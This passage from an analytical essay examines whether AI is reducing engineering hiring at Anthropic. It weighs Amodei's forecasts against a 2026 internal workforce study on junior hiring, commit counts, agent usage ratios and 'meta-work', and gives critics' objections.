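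A month later, Amodei was more pessimistic again. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lasting job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI copies human thinking so broadly. In a footnote, he warned that AI's pace might overwhelm both the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage, the two mechanisms he had used to explain why people would keep their jobs.

His company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, was calmer. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory saw no material effect of AI on American unemployment and expected none within a year. McCrory also found that people who knew more about a subject succeeded more often when they used Claude for it, and recovered better from its mistakes. This is good evidence that AI currently complements human expertise, though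 it comes from the wider economy rather than the labs.

Amodei's hopeful and gloomy remarks can both be true if they apply to different periods. In the arithmetic above, when AI does 90% of the work, each engineer produces ten times as much, and with an elasticity of 2 a company needs ten times as many engineers, but it needs none once AI does all the work. Real demand wouldn't jump so sharply, but it could keep rising until shortly before it collapsed. A lab's hiring would then give outsiders very little warning that full automation was close.

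It can be rational to hire someone you'll need for only a few years. Suppose an engineer costs $500,000 a year plus $250,000 to recruit, contributes nothing for the first six months, and then does work worth $1 million a year. The company breaks even after 18 months. It gains $250,000 if it needs the engineer for two years and loses $250,000 if it needs them for only one. If the work is worth $3 million a year, which is plausible at a company with revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee, the company breaks even in a little over eight months.

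A lab that thought this way would prefer people who become useful quickly, and the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring has indeed shrunk. But the share would also shrink if Claude were taking over junior engineers' tasks, so the decline is weak evidence of how long the company expects to need the people it hires.

The hiring is hardest to defend if the possibility Amodei raised in January 2026 comes true on time and demand for engineers falls immediately. Models would then do most, perhaps all, of engineers' current work by January 2027, when many people who joined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 would barely have settled in. To justify hiring them, Amodei has to expect a delay between AI doing this work and companies needing far fewer engineers. The delay would probably have to be a year or more, assuming an engineer's work has an ordinary value. His five-step scale allows for such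 a delay, but he has never said how long he expects it to last.

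## What data from inside the labs show

Both sides accept that Anthropic employs more engineers than it did a year ago and that Claude writes most of the company's code. They disagree about whether Anthropic hires fewer engineers than it would without AI, whether it hires a different kind of engineer, and whether the extra code amounts to more useful work.

Rising headcount at the labs is consistent with both the labs' claims and the critics' view that the labs oversell their models. If the critics are right, AI should have had little effect on how many engineers a lab hires or which ones, and useful output should have risen much less than the volume of code, which might have risen sharply. If the labs are right, some managers should say they need fewer people, new hires should be stronger in judgment than in routine coding, and engineers who use AI agents should get more done than colleagues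 who don't.

Wilmers and colleagues' study of Anthropic's workforce, published on 16 October 2026, ten days before the company filed to sell shares, provides the most detailed evidence. They used employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output in several jobs, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards on job candidates. They also interviewed 17 employees, according to 华尔街见闻. Anthropic released charts and totals but no raw data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

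### The fall in junior hiring

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. In other departments, they still made up about a quarter of both hires and staff, so a company-wide preference for experienced people is unlikely to explain the change.

The timing also suggests that AI played a part. Advertisements for junior technical jobs fell most sharply after December 2025, and core technical teams began discussing their lower demand for juniors in January. Teams that used Claude heavily had found they could leave more routine coding and debugging to it. One employee said that performance engineers, who make programs run faster, could do more than before, and that this "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". By April, engineering and research teams had made junior recruitment a lower priority.

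The company was growing so fast that a smaller share of junior hires didn't necessarily mean fewer junior hires. The junior share of technical hiring fell by two-thirds, but Dominguez (2026) wrote in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that junior technical hiring itself "fell by two-thirds". If a company triples its technical hiring while the junior share drops from 27% to 9%, it hires as many juniors as before.

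By a rough estimate, Anthropic may have been hiring at least as many juniors in mid-2026 as in early 2025, though far fewer than if juniors had kept their earlier share of hires. If the company grew steadily between its reported headcounts, it had about 1,160 employees in March 2025 and 4,030 in June 2026. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the company. If that fall covers the same two dates, their number grew from about 700 to 2,250, and the number of juniors among them from about 150 to 315. The monthly increase in technical staff would have roughly quadrupled, enough to offset the fall in the junior share of hires. Junior hiring may not stay at that level, since juniors accounted for only 6% of the technical posts Anthropic was advertising.

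It is harder to tell whether Anthropic hired fewer engineers overall than it would have without AI. If technical staff had remained 61% of the company, Anthropic would have had about 200 (9%) more of them in June 2026. But AI may not explain the whole gap. Wilmers and colleagues attribute the falling technical share partly to the normal growth of business departments as a company gets bigger, and partly to coding tools that let other employees build software themselves. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 described a salesperson at Anthropic who built a data dashboard in three or four hours, which had previously been far beyond their abilities.

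The April 2026 survey of managers is more direct evidence. Roughly one in three machine-learning managers and one in five software managers reported that AI had reduced their hiring, but they did not say by how much. If each of them had halved their hiring, the others had changed nothing, and all the teams were the same size, machine-learning hiring would be about 17% lower than without AI, and software hiring 10% lower. An effect of that size would be easy to miss in a company that triples in a year, and much smaller than a listener might expect from the forecast that models will soon do most of an engineer's job.

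### A different kind of engineer

Anthropic's interview scorecards are the evidence that its hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment. The researchers used software to classify interviewers' comments about thousands of people hired since 2024. The share of assessments for technical jobs that mentioned AI tools rose from about 5% to 15%. One hiring manager expected models to remain good at some things and bad at others, and so wanted people who could move between fields.

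Hochstein infers from this that Anthropic trusts its agents with well-defined tasks, which companies used to give to juniors, but doesn't yet trust them with a senior engineer's decisions. That is the most natural reading, and it supports the labs' account of what they are hiring for. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because interviewers may have started writing about judgment once it became fashionable to look for it, and because the scorecards cover only people who got the job.

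Some existing employees changed jobs too. A design team that wrote short text for Claude's website, such as greetings, built a system that let AI write it, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that among people who had been at Anthropic for at least a year, the monthly chance of moving to another department was 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. A fast-growing company has plenty of other jobs for people whose work AI takes over, but the same automation might have led to redundancies in a company that had stopped growing.

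Hochstein worries about where the next generation of senior engineers will come from if companies stop training juniors. Juniors who are hired may also learn less from their colleagues. In an earlier study by Anthropic, an employee said that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often" because they asked Claude first. Wilmers and colleagues concede that none of the company's measures to protect its workers, which include share ownership and internal transfers, directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring. Token Runner quotes them as saying that protections for existing staff "will not benefit those not hired to begin with".

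### How much more each engineer produces

By mid-2026 the average engineer at Anthropic was making 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025. Gains in other jobs were smaller. Data scientists each ran 3.1 times as many database queries, and legal staff handled 3.1 times as many contracts. Salespeople each made 1.7 times as many deals, and recruiters each made 1.4 times as many hires.

Dominguez trusts the commit figure least, with good reason. A commit can contain one line or a thousand, and an agent may divide a job into more commits than a person would. The company also had about 1.7 times as many technical staff at the end of those six months as at the start, on the same assumption of steady growth. If each commit had stayed as valuable as before, Anthropic would have been doing almost nine times as much engineering. It is more likely that the average commit became less valuable, though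 such an increase isn't impossible for a company whose revenue was growing so quickly.

To separate the effect of AI from the effect of growth, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month in which he or she used agents at least five times. Their method, a regression with two-way fixed effects, has this general form:

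*output of engineer i in month t = aᵢ + mₜ + b × (1 if i has adopted agents by t, otherwise 0) + error*

The term *aᵢ* accounts for lasting differences between engineers, such as one always writing more code than the others. The term *mₜ* accounts for anything that affects everyone in a given month, such as a product launch. The coefficient *b* is the change in an engineer's output after adopting agents, beyond the change among engineers who hadn't adopted them. It was positive and statistically significant.

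This is better evidence than the fivefold rise in commits, because company-wide growth can't explain it. But the engineers chose when to adopt agents, and the researchers caution that "tool adoption is not random". An engineer might start using agents in the month a project begins to need a lot of code. Output would have risen anyway, and neither *aᵢ* nor *mₜ* would remove that increase. The comparison could also exaggerate the benefit to the company if the other engineers wrote less because they were reviewing the adopters' code.

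Wilmers and colleagues then checked whether agents were producing worse code by comparing agent-written code with code the same engineer had written by hand in the same month and directory. They measured how much of each was deleted within 90 days, how much was removed in bug fixes, and how often a change was reversed outright. They also counted signs of hasty work, such as notes to fix something later. The two kinds of code were deleted or reversed at about the same rate.

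This counts against the suspicion that agents mostly produce bad code that engineers soon have to remove. It doesn't show that the code was useful, since a feature nobody wants can go unchanged for 90 days. Engineers may also give agents the easier changes within a directory and keep the harder ones. And even at an equal failure rate, more changes mean more failures. If engineers reverse 4 of every 100 changes, a team that goes from 100 changes a month to 500 will reverse 20 a month instead of 4.

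Anthropic had published two other estimates in June 2026. One was that each engineer was producing eight times as much code. The other came from a survey of 130 employees, whose median answer was that they got four times as much done with AI. Along with Amodei's estimate from February, that makes four very different estimates of AI's effect on productivity.

| What someone measured or estimated | Increase | Source |
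| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall speed-up from coding models | 1.15 to 1.2 times | Amodei's guess, February 2026 |
| Employees' own output with AI | 4 times (median) | 130 Anthropic staff, June 2026 |
| Commits per engineer | 5.1 times | Wilmers and colleagues, December 2025 to mid-2026 |
| Code per engineer | 8 times | Anthropic, June 2026 |

The figures can differ this much without any of them being wrong. The amount of code rises most because code is what agents produce most easily, and some of it is code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Employees estimating their own output can leave that code out and allow for the parts of their job that AI hasn't made faster. But they may also overestimate it, like the developers in the study Patel cited, who felt faster with AI while getting less done. Amodei was guessing at the overall effect several months before the other measurements,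 when the models were weaker.

Even for one person, the amount of code is a rough guide to the amount of work. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compared the number of lines one technical employee committed each day in January with an estimate of how many minutes of work that day's tasks represented. The number of lines explained about 46% of the variation in the estimates. Some lines are harder to write than others, some code is never committed, and people often don't commit code on the day they write it.

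So the critics are right that producing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much work. But the comparison between engineers makes it hard to argue that agents added nothing. The gain in useful engineering is probably well below five times, though none of these measures shows how far below.

### Agents that wait for people

By August 2026, Anthropic's employees were running six hours of agent work for every hour they worked themselves. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1. These ratios are based on a 40-hour week for each employee, so six to one means about 240 hours of agent work per person per week. Hours from agents running at the same time are added together, so three agents that each work for an hour count as three hours, even if one person could have done the whole job in 20 minutes. The ratio therefore measures how heavily people use agents, but it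 is weak evidence of how much the agents achieve.

Accounts of the study differ on when agents overtook people. Dominguez and 华尔街见闻 give March 2026, counting both agents that run on their own and those that employees direct. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, gives May. The later date might refer only to agents that employees direct, which would have taken longer to overtake people.

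Agents could have worked for longer if people had answered them sooner. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to give an instruction or approve a step. Meanwhile, staff were usually busy with something else, often another agent. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger.

Engineers also could not read everything their agents wrote. At 250 words a minute, a member of the engineering and research departments would need 424 hours to read one week's output, and a week has only 168 hours. The figure was 43 hours in finance and accounting and 12 hours in marketing and communications. Engineers therefore have to choose which small part of the output to check.

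This has created what the researchers call "meta-work", such as writing instructions for groups of agents, setting agents to review one another, and building tools to monitor them. It rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure teams. The researchers measured this by having software classify a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. The 22% therefore leaves out work done without Claude, although Bot Mutiny describes it as a share of employees' time.

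This is the study's best support for the claim that AI makes engineers more valuable, because if agents spend most of their time waiting for people, another engineer can put more of them to work. But Hochstein points out that the researchers never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent costs very little, and a company can gain from having ten agents ready even if eight are always waiting. Anthropic would need to know what the extra agent work was worth before concluding that it was short of people.

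More people also need more coordination. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who managed nobody spent 16% more. Much of the meta-work is meant to reduce the attention agents need. For example, one engineer had an agent sort requests from other agents. If such methods work well, the shortage of human attention that now gives Anthropic a reason to hire will ease, perhaps quickly.

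### Doubts about the study

Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the study reflected the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares" and objected that no independent auditors had assessed it. Anthropic does have a conflict of interest. It sells Claude to employers partly as a way to get more work from fewer people, so both the rise in output and the fall in junior hiring help its case to investors. It has less to gain from reporting that its agents spend most of a session waiting, or that it keeps needing more technical staff. The conflict of interest casts most doubt on the output figures, because they depend so much on the choice of measure.

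Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, accepted that Anthropic was hiring fewer entry-level workers but called it "shortsighted". Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University found that the job market for occupations exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and he suggested that some employers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. That explanation doesn't fit Anthropic well, since it was expanding and had no mass layoffs to explain. Its managers could still have preferred experienced engineers for other reasons and cited AI as the cause.

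Data from a single company also lack a control group. Over the same months, Anthropic tripled in size, sold far more of its product and gave its staff several new models, and there is no similar company without AI to compare it with. The researchers found that its revenue per employee, adjusted for inflation, was two to four times that of Google and Meta at the same age. But Anthropic spends more on computing than on staff, so the gap may exist only because it runs a different kind of business.

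Evidence from other employers suggests that the fall in junior hiring may not be peculiar to Anthropic. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to measure the 16% relative fall in employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall remained when they adjusted for shocks to particular firms and when they excluded technology companies, while employment of experienced workers held steady. According to Dominguez, an August 2026 update put the relative fall at about 19% and attributed it to fewer hires rather than more layoffs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) also reports few layoffs but less hiring, based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Because these companies are Anthropic's customers, they are not a random sample.

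In a company survey reported by 爱范儿, Anthropic's employees expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work in four years. The survey included employees who aren't engineers, and engineers' work is probably easier to automate than most. Even so, that timetable is much slower than Amodei's end-to-end forecast of January 2026. If managers shared their staff's expectations, they would have good reason to keep hiring engineers.
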